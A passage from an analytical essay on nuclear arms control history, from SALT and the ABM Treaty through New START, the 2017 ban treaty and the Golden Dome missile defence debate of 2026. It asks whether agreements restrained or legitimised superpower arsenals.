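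Oyos writes that the White House also promised more conventional spending, partly to win the military's support for the treaty. George McGovern, who wanted deep cuts, concluded in October that bargaining with the Soviets and then with the Senate was pushing arms levels up. *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), in the FAS Public Interest Report, quotes him saying that the country was "ending up with both a SALT treaty and arms escalation". The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by nine votes to six, but despite Carter's bargaining, the full Senate never voted on it.

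### The test ban and New START

The Joint Chiefs had made a similar bargain in 1963 over the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They supported it on condition that the United States kept up an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its ability to detect Soviet violations. President Kennedy accepted these "safeguards", and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

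The United States then conducted nearly 700 underground tests before stopping in 1992. The safeguards did not set a budget or a number of tests, and the laboratories would have wanted to continue anyway. But Kennedy's promise gave supporters of testing a commitment to cite against the complete ban that Alva Myrdal wanted.

The sums were clearer in the 2010 bargain over New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In May the Obama administration told Congress that it planned to spend $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, led senators who wanted more money for the laboratories and factories. In November the administration raised the $80 billion to about $85 billion, with $4.1 billion of the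 increase to come in the first five years. The Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26, with Kyl voting against it.

At the 2010 rate of about $6.4 billion a year, the warhead complex would have cost $64 billion over the decade, so the final plan was about $21 billion higher before adjusting for inflation. Not all of that increase was due to the treaty, since Obama had proposed an increase in February, before he signed New START, and many officials thought the laboratories needed it. The roughly $5 billion he added in November is a better estimate of what the last votes cost. Congress did not fully honour the bargain, providing about $7.2 billion of the $7.6 billion he requested for 2012.

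### Whether Washington would have bought the weapons anyway

Defenders of arms control reply that presidents were promising weapons they already intended to buy. This is largely true of Trident and the B-1. In 1979 many of the treaty's supporters thought the same of the MX. The Federation of American Scientists reported that arms controllers generally assumed the missile might be just as inevitable without SALT II. Many expected it to "fall of its own weight" once its basing problems became clear.

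The Federation also reported doubts about this reasoning. Some doves had supported the treaty because they thought it would make the MX easier to defeat, and they were uneasy that Carter had tied the two together. Some hawks had begun to suspect that rejecting the treaty would divide Americans instead of uniting them behind more weapons. Both groups were starting to think that ratifying the treaty might produce more weapons than rejecting it.

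According to the Nitze biography, neither Nixon nor Ford could muster the political will to fund the MX, which gives that suspicion some support. But the programme also continued after the treaty had lost its chance in the Senate. Carter had planned 200 missiles, moving among thousands of shelters. Reagan abandoned the shelters in 1981, and Congress eventually limited deployment to 50 missiles in existing silos. The first ten became operational in December 1986, a month after the United States breached SALT II, and the rest followed by the end of 1988. The basing problem that the doves had identified therefore helped to cut the programme by three-quarters, but it did not end it as they had expected.

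This is good evidence that the MX did not need a ratified SALT II, but weaker evidence that arms control did not help the missile. In March 1985 Reagan argued that refusing to fund the MX would undercut American negotiators at new arms talks in Geneva, and the House voted by 219 to 213 to authorise 21 more missiles. The margin was narrow enough that the bargaining-chip argument could have decided the vote.

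Slow negotiations could also add weapons. A budget paper in the Ford Library records requests for $256 million for Minuteman III missiles and $55 million for their re-entry vehicles. According to the paper, the pace of SALT had made it necessary to keep open the country's only production line for long-range missiles. Together, the requests exceeded the $168 million of new work that Laird proposed after SALT I, even allowing for inflation.

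Carter's promise of faster growth in defence spending is probably the clearest case of a president offering more than he had planned in order to win votes for SALT. But Reagan soon raised the defence budget faster than Carter had promised, so the offer probably made little difference to American forces after 1981.

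## Whether agreements made large arsenals acceptable

An agreement could help preserve an arsenal even if it led nobody to buy more weapons. George Kistiakowsky expected the Vladivostok accord to help preserve arsenals for ten years, and Alva Myrdal made a similar charge against both superpowers in her 1976 book.

The claim involves a chain of causes. Two governments sign an agreement and present the weapons it permits as responsible. The public then worries less about nuclear war, so legislators hear fewer demands for cuts and can refuse them more easily. Countries without nuclear weapons also find it harder to object, because the nuclear powers can reply that they are already negotiating.

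If agreements made large arsenals acceptable, officials should have cited them when defending those arsenals. Polls should show that fear fell soon after a signing, and by more than other events would explain. Some legislators who had wanted cuts should have approved new weapons because of talks or treaties. Complaints at the United Nations should have become rarer or less effective. Any of these effects could also occur without the others. For example, officials could boast of a treaty that didn't reassure anyone.

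### Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states and required every other party to do without nuclear weapons. All parties undertook in Article VI to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article set no deadline and named no measures. Egeland (2021), in *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, calls it deliberately vague. The Soviet Union and the United States, which chaired the negotiations, accepted the article only after other states made clear they would not join a treaty that made them permanently second-class.

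The superpowers could cite SALT as evidence that they were meeting their disarmament obligations under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The preambles of both 1972 agreements mentioned those obligations. When the treaty's parties met in Geneva in May 1975 to review it, the Soviet delegation said there had been appreciable progress on disarmament.

The declaration in the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (1975) welcomed recent arms agreements as steps towards carrying out Article VI, but in the same sentence expressed "serious concern" that the nuclear arms race was "continuing unabated". It also urged the superpowers to conclude the agreement outlined at Vladivostok and then to negotiate significant reductions. The non-nuclear states therefore endorsed SALT as a form of compliance but did not accept it as enough.

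Many non-aligned states wanted firmer commitments. They drafted protocols linking disarmament to the number of countries that had joined the NPT, and as many as 20 of the 58 parties at the conference sponsored them. Under one draft, the nuclear powers in the treaty would have stopped underground tests for ten years once it had 100 parties, nine more than it had then, and for three more years with every five further members. Another would have halved the Vladivostok ceilings when membership reached 100. The superpowers refused, and told the other delegations that strategic weapons were a bilateral matter. The United States tested a 380-kiloton bomb underground in Nevada during the conference.

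Objections like these began before SALT I and continued after it. In 1967, the Wilson Center reports, Myrdal warned that the NPT was bringing "the thunder of political criticism" down on the great powers. In 1970 Tanzania's delegate at the UN wondered whether the talks were a charade. In 1974 Thailand complained that a new US-Soviet treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons seemed to legitimise the tests Thailand wanted to stop.

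The agreements did not silence the non-aligned states. The superpowers mostly ignored these states, but it is hard to blame SALT for that because they had done so before it too. The non-nuclear states lost influence more clearly in 1995, when the parties to the NPT made it permanent instead of letting it lapse, partly in return for a promise to complete a comprehensive test ban by 1996. Governments finished the test ban treaty that year, but it has still not come into force, and the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let the NPT expire.

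SALT II is a better example of criticism softening. In *A History of Nuclear Haves and Have-Nots*, a review of a book by Egeland, the political scientist Egel (2025) notes that the non-aligned states welcomed SALT II after scorning SALT I. Egeland attributes this to a change in the diplomatic setting, not in the content of SALT. In 1978 the UN General Assembly had held its first special session on disarmament, which gave smaller countries more of a voice. If he is right, these states were responding more to being treated as participants than to the treaty. Egel sees a drawback in this, since countries that want recognition as well as disarmament may undervalue real cuts that the nuclear powers negotiate without them.

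### The idea of a hegemonic order

Ritchie's *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order* places these disputes within a larger system of "hegemony", meaning dominance that rests partly on the consent of the weaker side. In his account, the nuclear powers keep their position through weapons, institutions and ideas. The main institution is the NPT, which its five nuclear-weapon states use to legitimise keeping their arsenals. Another is US-Soviet arms control, which he argues displaced disarmament as the way to reduce nuclear danger. The most important idea is that nuclear deterrence is safe and necessary when "responsible" states practise it. Citing the arms control scholar Neil Cooper, Ritchie adds that, in this way of thinking, Western nuclear weapons are good for peace and the same weapons elsewhere threaten it.

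Egeland examines five newspaper articles that George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn published between 2007 and 2013. The four retired American officials called for a world without nuclear weapons and compared it to a mountaintop that nobody could yet see. They also wanted the United States to protect its deterrent and modernise the laboratories and factories behind it. Egeland argues that such a distant goal makes the existing arsenal easier to justify. He finds the same pattern in UN debates in 2014 and 2015, when France rejected a proposed ban on nuclear weapons and called step-by-step disarmament the only realistic approach.

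Memories of past agreements can serve the same purpose. Egeland (2020) argues in *Who stole disarmament?* that nostalgia for the arms control of the late 1980s and 1990s makes people overconfident in familiar methods and helps governments discredit new ones.

The UN debates are good evidence that governments use step-by-step arms control as an argument against more ambitious disarmament. They do not show that the argument changes anyone's mind, and newspaper articles from 2007 cannot establish what the Senate or the UN would have done in the 1970s without SALT. Egeland's theory is also hard to refute. He treats the unfinished test ban as a failure of the step-by-step approach. He acknowledges that warhead numbers have fallen substantially since 1986, but gives this little weight because enough remain to cause a nuclear winter, and he does not say how large a reduction would count against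 his theory.

Many non-nuclear governments doubted the promise in Article VI from the start, and Egeland does not think the nuclear powers fooled anyone. He attributes the non-nuclear governments' compliance to what the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk called cynical reason, in which people stop believing in an arrangement but go along with it because they expect resistance to fail. Officials in nuclear states do this too. In the 1960s Robert McNamara asked Congress for more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he feared a smaller request would not be credible.

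This differs from the original claim because it doesn't require agreements to reassure anybody, as long as their critics feel that objecting is pointless. But critics facing two countries with thousands of warheads might have felt that anyway, so it is difficult to say what the agreements added.

### The quiet after 1963

The best evidence that an agreement calmed the public comes from before SALT. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64 per cent of Americans in a 1959 poll named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem, and by 1964 the figure was 16 per cent. The large protest movements of the late 1950s and early 1960s shrank. But the United States moved its testing underground and carried out about twice as many tests as it had before the treaty.

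Some of the relief was justified. Many protesters had feared radioactive fallout, which was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and the treaty ended most of it. The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 also reduced fear, and from 1965 the Vietnam War drew the attention of many people who might otherwise have campaigned against the bomb. Boyer listed the treaty's false reassurance as one of several causes of the lull. In Britain, the marches of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament had begun to shrink before the treaty.

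SALT came too late to have caused the lull, which had lasted nearly nine years by the time Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I. The talks might have prolonged the lull, but few people were following them closely. In a 1979 poll, only about a quarter of Americans could name the two countries that were negotiating. People can feel reassured that somebody is dealing with a problem, but the terms of SALT probably had little effect on public fear when so few people knew even this much about the talks.

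### The freeze movement

Kistiakowsky's ten years would have ended in November 1984, but the largest American movement against nuclear weapons appeared well before then. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying them. That November, on the day Reagan won the presidency, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts endorsed such a freeze. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. Later that year voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and national polls generally found that about 70 per cent of Americans supported one. Mark Hatfield, who had proposed a freeze during the SALT II debate, sponsored a resolution for one with Edward Kennedy.

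The timing seems to support the legitimation claim, since the movement took off after SALT II had failed, when no president could say that a treaty was taking care of the problem. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Reagan's military build-up and his officials' careless remarks about surviving a nuclear war came in the same years and may also explain the movement's growth. In Western Europe the protests were largest in countries due to receive new American missiles, which SALT II had not prevented.

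Later events fit the claim badly. The superpowers began to negotiate over the missiles in Europe in November 1981, but demonstrations there kept growing until 1983. The American movement faded after 1984, about three years before the two countries signed another nuclear arms treaty. Public alarm seems to have followed visible dangers, such as fallout and new missiles, more closely than it followed diplomacy.

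Two votes in Congress provide better evidence for the claim. On 4 May 1983 the House of Representatives passed an amended freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. On 24 May it voted by 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile, after Reagan had promised moderate members that he would be more flexible in arms talks. The House has 435 seats, so at least 82 members voted for both measures. Some of them probably thought the missile would help the negotiators. Even so, Reagan's promise about arms talks had made it easier for freeze supporters to vote for a new weapon.

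SALT may also have taken up the effort of people who wanted deeper cuts. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, ended up defending ceilings it had criticised as too high. But George McGovern used the ratification debate to win his resolution on deep cuts.

### Promises that critics could use

Defenders of partial agreements reply that a government that cites a promise invites others to hold it to that promise. The non-aligned states did this in 1975 by basing their demands on Article VI. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the duty to negotiate included a duty to conclude the negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued Britain, India and Pakistan in 2014 for failing to meet this duty, but the court ruled in 2016 that it had no jurisdiction.

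These cases produced no disarmament, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that agreements take away the right to object. *The Struggle for Abolition* (Egeland 2025) finds that new efforts in disarmament diplomacy have typically followed crises of legitimacy in the nuclear order. Article VI gave the nuclear powers an excuse in the short term, but it helped make such crises possible by giving everyone else a standard by which to judge them later.

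Protesters and negotiators also needed each other. Forsberg's freeze was to be mutual and verifiable, so diplomats would have had to work out its terms. Governments in turn used negotiations to answer protest. In December 1979 the NATO countries decided both to deploy the new missiles in Europe and to offer talks on limiting them, partly because they doubted that voters would accept the missiles alone. The offer did not prevent the protests, but the first missiles arrived on schedule in 1983. As the critics would expect, the talks had helped governments defend the deployment, though the protests had also given them a reason to keep talking.

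### The prohibition treaty of 2017

Supporters of disarmament eventually wrote a treaty without the nuclear powers. In July 2017, 122 states at the UN adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. Unlike SALT, which specified how many missiles a country could keep, it treats every nuclear weapon as illegitimate, whoever owns it. It bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, hosting, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons.

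Its supporters hoped to change what governments considered acceptable, even governments that refused to sign. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017) during the negotiations described the aim as a "crisis of legitimacy" for the possession of nuclear weapons and for deterrence. It cited the slave trade and colonialism, which states had long defended before accepting a norm against them. The comparison shows that such change is possible but suggests that the treaty could need many decades to achieve it.

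The first review conference of the nuclear weapons ban treaty took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reported that 101 countries had joined or were joining. None of the nine nuclear-armed states was among them, nor were the NATO members, Japan, South Korea or Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection. Sweden, which Myrdal had represented in Geneva, has also stayed out, and it joined NATO in 2024.

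According to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), members of the nuclear ban treaty called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" in their review conference's declaration and expressed alarm that governments were relying on it more. They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, though Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that they had not settled how to fund it long term.

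New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. If agreements shield arsenals from criticism, the two governments have lost that protection, and pressure on them should grow. So far the ban treaty has not created enough pressure, according to the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement delivered at the conference. The association credited the treaty with strengthening norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but said it was not an adequate response by itself. It urged the members to press the major nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces, and the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

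## The ABM Treaty as evidence that an agreement can prevent a race

SALT's defenders had their strongest case in missile defence. In 1979 testimony quoted in *The SALT Process*, William Perry saw little success on offensive weapons but called the ABM Treaty "a substantial arms control success". Neither country built a nationwide defence in the almost thirty years the treaty was in force. It is harder to show that the treaty prevented them from doing so, because the American system it limited was already in trouble.

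### Why defences might lead to more warheads

In his San Francisco speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) argued that American security depended on being able to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise attack. Planners had to assume the "worst plausible case", and the United States would keep this ability whatever the Soviets intended. If the Soviets built defences, the United States would therefore add enough warheads to get through them, and Soviet planners could be expected to respond to American defences in the same way. In a passage reprinted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), McNamara said that even "realistically potential actions" by one side would trigger reactions on the other. A defence could therefore provoke a build-up before anybody knew whether it worked.

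He said in private that if the United States built a $10 billion defence and the Soviets did nothing, an American first strike would kill 70 million Soviets and Soviet retaliation would kill only 15 million Americans. The Soviets would have to add weapons until they could again kill about 80 million Americans, and the United States would then have to expand both its defences and its offensive forces.

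A simplified case shows how this can leave the defender worse off. McNamara said that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Suppose American planners want 400 warheads to arrive, and the Soviets build 1,000 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. Planners who assume that every interceptor works will send 1,400 warheads. If only half of the interceptors work, 900 warheads arrive, more than twice as many as if the Soviets had built no defence. Planners who also expect the defence to double before their new missiles are ready will send 2,400. If it stays at 1,000 interceptors and half of them work, 1,900 warheads arrive. With a dependable limit of 100 interceptors, the planners would need to send only 500.

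Lyndon Johnson and McNamara put this reasoning to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and he rejected it (American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*). McNamara himself did not fully act on it. In the San Francisco speech he also announced a limited missile defence against China, while warning that a heavy system would give the Soviets a strong motive to offset it (U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967)).

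Other critics doubt that arms races work like this at all. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021) complained that opponents of American weapons programmes had repeated the idea since the early 1960s without looking carefully enough at the history. The Soviets kept adding missile launchers after the United States had stopped, which is hard to explain if each side merely reacts to the other. The narrower claim that missile defences lead the other side to add offensive weapons has better support. American officials had justified MIRVs partly as a way to penetrate Soviet defences, and the 550 Minuteman IIIs alone added 1,100 warheads, although the Soviets had fewer than 100 interceptors around Moscow.

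### What the treaty banned

Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) prohibited a defence of the whole country and any "base for such a defense". The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, one to defend the capital and the other to defend a field of ICBM silos. According to an official narrative republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not combine into a regional defence.

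The negotiators also limited radars, because a defence cannot aim its interceptors without them and large ones take years to build. A missile field could have up to two large radars and eighteen smaller ones. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

Article V banned the two countries from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could not build launchers that fired several interceptors at once or reloaded rapidly, or give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles. They promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and set up a commission to discuss suspected violations. The treaty had no expiry date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if it decided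 that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

A protocol signed in July 1974 reduced the number of missile defense sites each country was allowed from two to one. The Soviets kept their site at Moscow, and the Americans kept the one protecting a missile field in North Dakota. Each country could switch once between defending its capital and defending a missile field. Both gave up little, since neither had finished a second site.

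| American plan or limit | Extent |
|---|---|
| "Thin" version of Nike-X, 1960s | 15 or 25 cities |
| "Thick" version of Nike-X, 1960s | 25 or 50 cities |
| Safeguard, full plan of 1969 | 12 sites |
| Safeguard, first phase | 2 missile fields |
| Pentagon's aim in 1971 | 4 sites |
| Treaty of 1972 | 2 sites, 200 interceptors |
| Protocol of 1974 | 1 site, 100 interceptors |

The Johnson administration considered the Nike-X system before it chose a limited defence against China. The ABM Treaty's limits were far below what the Pentagon had planned, whereas the ceilings on offensive weapons were mostly at or above American plans.

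### How rival camps supported the same text

Johnson wanted an agreement mainly to avoid the cost of a race to build defences. Maurer writes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that Johnson also feared conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences without a matching Soviet limit.

Nixon, by contrast, had promised voters some kind of missile defence, and his officials disagreed about how much of it to trade away. Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought any deployment would upset the balance with the Soviets and wanted to ban ABMs quickly. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better defence than anything the Soviets could build. They wanted any agreement to allow all twelve Safeguard sites.

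In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over money for Safeguard's first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. The vote convinced Laird and Packard that Congress would not soon pay for twelve sites, and they worried that nothing comparable would restrain the Soviets. They began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number the Senate had authorised for the United States. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed very low limits, and the Soviets at once accepted them in principle.

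The Pentagon soon regretted the offer. Senate debates that summer suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended only missile fields. In 1971 American negotiators demanded four sites to the Soviets' one, then two to one, while the Soviets insisted on equality. Laird and Packard next proposed putting short-range interceptors beside every American silo. This would have required thousands of interceptors and hundreds of radars, while Soviet defenses would still have been confined to Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they thought the Soviets would accept only equality.

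Laird and Packard did get smaller concessions. The United States could keep testing fixed land-based systems and could research, but not test, new technologies. Smith's allies had argued that a complete ban would be easier to check, since any test would be a breach. The Pentagon accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep its own tests. Officials at the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff also insisted on the withdrawal clause, which the Soviets and the stability camp thought unnecessary.

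The treaty therefore suited people with opposite hopes. Smith's side had permanent limits on a technology it considered dangerous. Laird's side had stopped the Soviets while American research continued, and could wait for a Congress willing to pay for more missile defence. In the 1980s many advocates of disarmament also supported the treaty, arguing that deep cuts in missiles were possible only if neither country had defences that could stop the few that remained.

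### How well the treaty held

The treaty's most serious challenge came after 1983, when Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a nationwide defence that would include weapons in space. His officials argued that the treaty allowed tests of some new technologies. Many in Congress disagreed, and in 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that a stricter reading of the treaty would prohibit. Maurer points out that the technology was not ready for serious testing or deployment anyway. Still, Reagan's opponents could cite the treaty against weapons that had not existed in 1972. The Interim Agreement contained no similar rule against new offensive missiles.

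The Soviets did break the treaty once in an important way. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow early-warning radars. The Soviets first said it was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 they admitted it was a violation and agreed to dismantle it. The United States detected the breach years before the radar could have been of any use, as the negotiators had intended when they limited large radars.

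### Whether Congress would have stopped Safeguard anyway

The earlier formula compares a ceiling with what a country would otherwise have built. The treaty prevented ten American sites if the United States would otherwise have built Safeguard's twelve, but none if it would have built only the two that the Senate had authorised, as Nixon privately assumed.

Safeguard had both technical and political weaknesses. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and engineers did not fully understand how several nuclear explosions close together would affect them. Time's 1969 profile *Kissinger* reports that many scientists thought the enemy could always improve its offence more easily and cheaply than the United States could improve its defence. Politicians also had to choose which cities to defend, and a State Department history records the expectation that people in unprotected cities would demand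 equal treatment. But *America's Cold Warrior*, the Nitze biography, calls it implausible that the country would ever have built nuclear-armed defences around New York or Washington.

Congress refused to pay for the Washington site and voted in 1975 to close the one in North Dakota. Both decisions support the sceptics. The closure left the United States with no missile defence, although the treaty allowed it 100 interceptors.

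That does not show what Congress would have done without a treaty. A hundred interceptors were of little use against a Soviet force that was acquiring MIRVs, and the treaty prevented the Army from adding more. Interest in protecting missile fields also returned. In 1979 the Federation of American Scientists warned that the Air Force would want to abandon the treaty to defend the MX. In the early 1970s the treaty probably prevented at most two more American sites, since Laird and Packard expected Congress to fund no more than four. It may have prevented more later, as American silos became more vulnerable.

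Less is known about Soviet plans. The system around Moscow was rudimentary, and the Soviets' quick acceptance of low limits suggests they were not eager to build much more. They may also have feared losing a contest in electronics. But Nitze thought that Soviet leaders faced no domestic resistance to military spending. If he was right, American planners could not have counted on Soviet politics to restrain missile defense as the Senate had.

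A treaty can also matter when neither country would have built a large defence. In the example of 1,000 interceptors, the number of extra warheads depends on how large a defence the planners expect. Even if the ABM Treaty prevented no defences, it could have prevented an offensive reaction by assuring each side that the other could not suddenly expand its defences.

### Warheads without defences to overcome

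The signatories wrote in the treaty's preamble that limits on ABMs would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Yet between the signing and 1979, each side added about 3,000 warheads, although neither faced a defence that required them.

The military still wanted MIRVs so that it could hit more targets. Kieninger finds that Nixon and Kissinger hoped a technological lead would restore some of the superiority the United States had lost. Nixon recalled that the American advantage had been ten to one during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Cautious planners could also argue for more warheads in case the Soviets left the treaty or secretly converted their anti-aircraft missiles into missile defenses.

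Safeguard might not have changed the totals much. If each of its twelve sites had held 100 interceptors, the Soviets would have needed about 1,200 more warheads to overcome it, less than half the number they added without it. A thick defence of American cities, or Laird's thousands of interceptors beside silos, could have provoked a much larger reaction. The growth in warheads therefore refutes the idea that banning defences would stop the offensive race, but it doesn't rule out that defences would have made the race worse.

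### Why this limit held when offensive limits did not

Each government came to fear the other's defences more than it valued its own. The Pentagon accepted a low limit on missile defences because it expected Congress to restrain the United States but nobody to restrain the Soviets. The United States was ahead in MIRVs, however, and its generals wanted them, so Nixon had little reason to give them up.

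Timing also helped the two sides agree. In 1972 the Soviets had one partial system and the Americans had none in operation, so neither had to scrap much. The United States had finished testing MIRVs two years earlier and was already putting them on missiles. Safeguard, the American system, also faced organised opposition from half the Senate.

The negotiators also closed off the obvious substitutes. A government that wanted more defence could not turn to ships, aircraft, satellites or anti-aircraft missiles, or build the radars in advance. The Interim Agreement, by contrast, left governments free to add warheads and cruise missiles. Money saved on defences may still have gone to offensive weapons, as Senator Muskie suspected, but the treaty did not shift the race to another kind of missile defence.

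The fear of the other side's defences was probably the most important of these conditions. Without it, Laird and Packard would have had no reason to support a low limit, and the treaty ended once their successors no longer had that fear.

### After the American withdrawal

By the late 1990s, many Americans who had valued the treaty for holding back the Soviets thought their own missile defence technology was ready, and they wanted protection from countries with small missile forces. The Clinton administration tried to amend the treaty to permit a limited defence, but Russia refused. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

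Russia did not add warheads after the withdrawal, although a simple version of the action-reaction argument implies that it should have. The two countries had signed an agreement to reduce their deployed warheads a month before the withdrawal took effect, and their totals kept falling for years. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

One reason for this calm is that the new American defence was small. The United States had 44 long-range interceptors in 2017, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, fewer than half of the 100 that the treaty had allowed at a single site. The treaty had been an obstacle to the Bush administration because it banned defending the whole country and testing ship-based and other mobile systems, not because it limited the number of interceptors.

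Russia did respond to the American withdrawal through the kinds of weapons it kept and built. The next day it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. START II had never come into force, and the Russian parliament had already made its approval depend on the ABM Treaty. In March 2018 Putin presented a new heavy ICBM, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered torpedo and Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target. He said that Russia had been working on such weapons since the United States left the ABM Treaty.

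His explanation is only partly convincing. Soviet engineers began the research behind Avangard in the 1980s to find ways past SDI, so some of the work was a reaction to American research that the treaty permitted. Russia could also have overwhelmed 44 interceptors with its existing missiles. The new weapons make more sense as insurance against defences that the United States might build later, which fits McNamara's remark about potential actions. But Putin also had prestige to gain from displaying them, and almost any new Russian missile could be explained as a response to some future American defence.

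### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered plans for a defence on that larger scale, which became Golden Dome. It is meant to stop missile attacks from major powers as well as smaller adversaries. Both its national scope and its interceptors in space would have violated the ABM Treaty.

Trump first put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system like the one he had described would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years (Hussein 2026, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*). More than 60 per cent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. They could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. That is 780 interceptors and over $70 billion for each target, so an attacker who can afford an eleventh missile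 still has the advantage that scientists described in the 1960s.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and says that outside estimates misunderstand the design. The Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. In April, Guetlein acknowledged that interceptors in space might be too expensive even for Golden Dome (Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026)). In September, he gave priority to stopping attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on American leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reported that the first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, will rely on newer technology. Twelve companies have passed ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

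Congress is again the main restraint. In August, Guetlein warned that Golden Dome would probably end without more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. In October, leading senators questioned whether the system would work and what it would cost (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). The administration had asked for about $17 billion for 2027, mostly through a special budget bill that the Senate's Republican leader thought unlikely to pass. In November, the Republican-led appropriations committee cut that request (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* put $9.4 billion for Golden Dome into the regular budget instead.

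The committee objected to paying for a long programme with one-time sums. It was not trying to prevent an arms race, and it gave other air and missile defences $35.6 billion. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* quotes a warning that rivals are fielding missiles "designed to evade or overwhelm our existing defenses". Putin had cited American defences to justify such missiles, which Americans can now use as a reason to build more defences. Congress may keep Golden Dome small because of its cost, as it did with Safeguard. But it sets the funding every year, so Russian and Chinese planners can't rely on its restraint as they could on a treaty that limited radars and required six months' notice of withdrawal.

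## Whether agreements restrained arsenals and led to later cuts

The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement have both ended, but later treaties kept some of their rules in force until February 2026. SALT's defenders can point to those rules even if most of its ceilings were too high to restrain either side. Incrementalism is the view that modest agreements are worth having both for themselves and as groundwork for stronger ones. On this view, SALT helped make possible the two treaties that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces as the Cold War ended.

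Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. In July 1991 Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. It limited each country to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules.

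### What INF and START took from SALT

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* calls SALT's achievements modest but credits a decade of talks with creating a small community of experts on each side. Those experts worked out the terms, definitions and counting rules that later treaties used, and some of them went on to negotiate START. Viktor Karpov led the Soviet delegation at the end of SALT II and again when the START talks opened in 1982. Paul Nitze, who had campaigned against SALT II, led the American side of an all-night session at Reykjavik in 1986 that settled on START's limits of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads.

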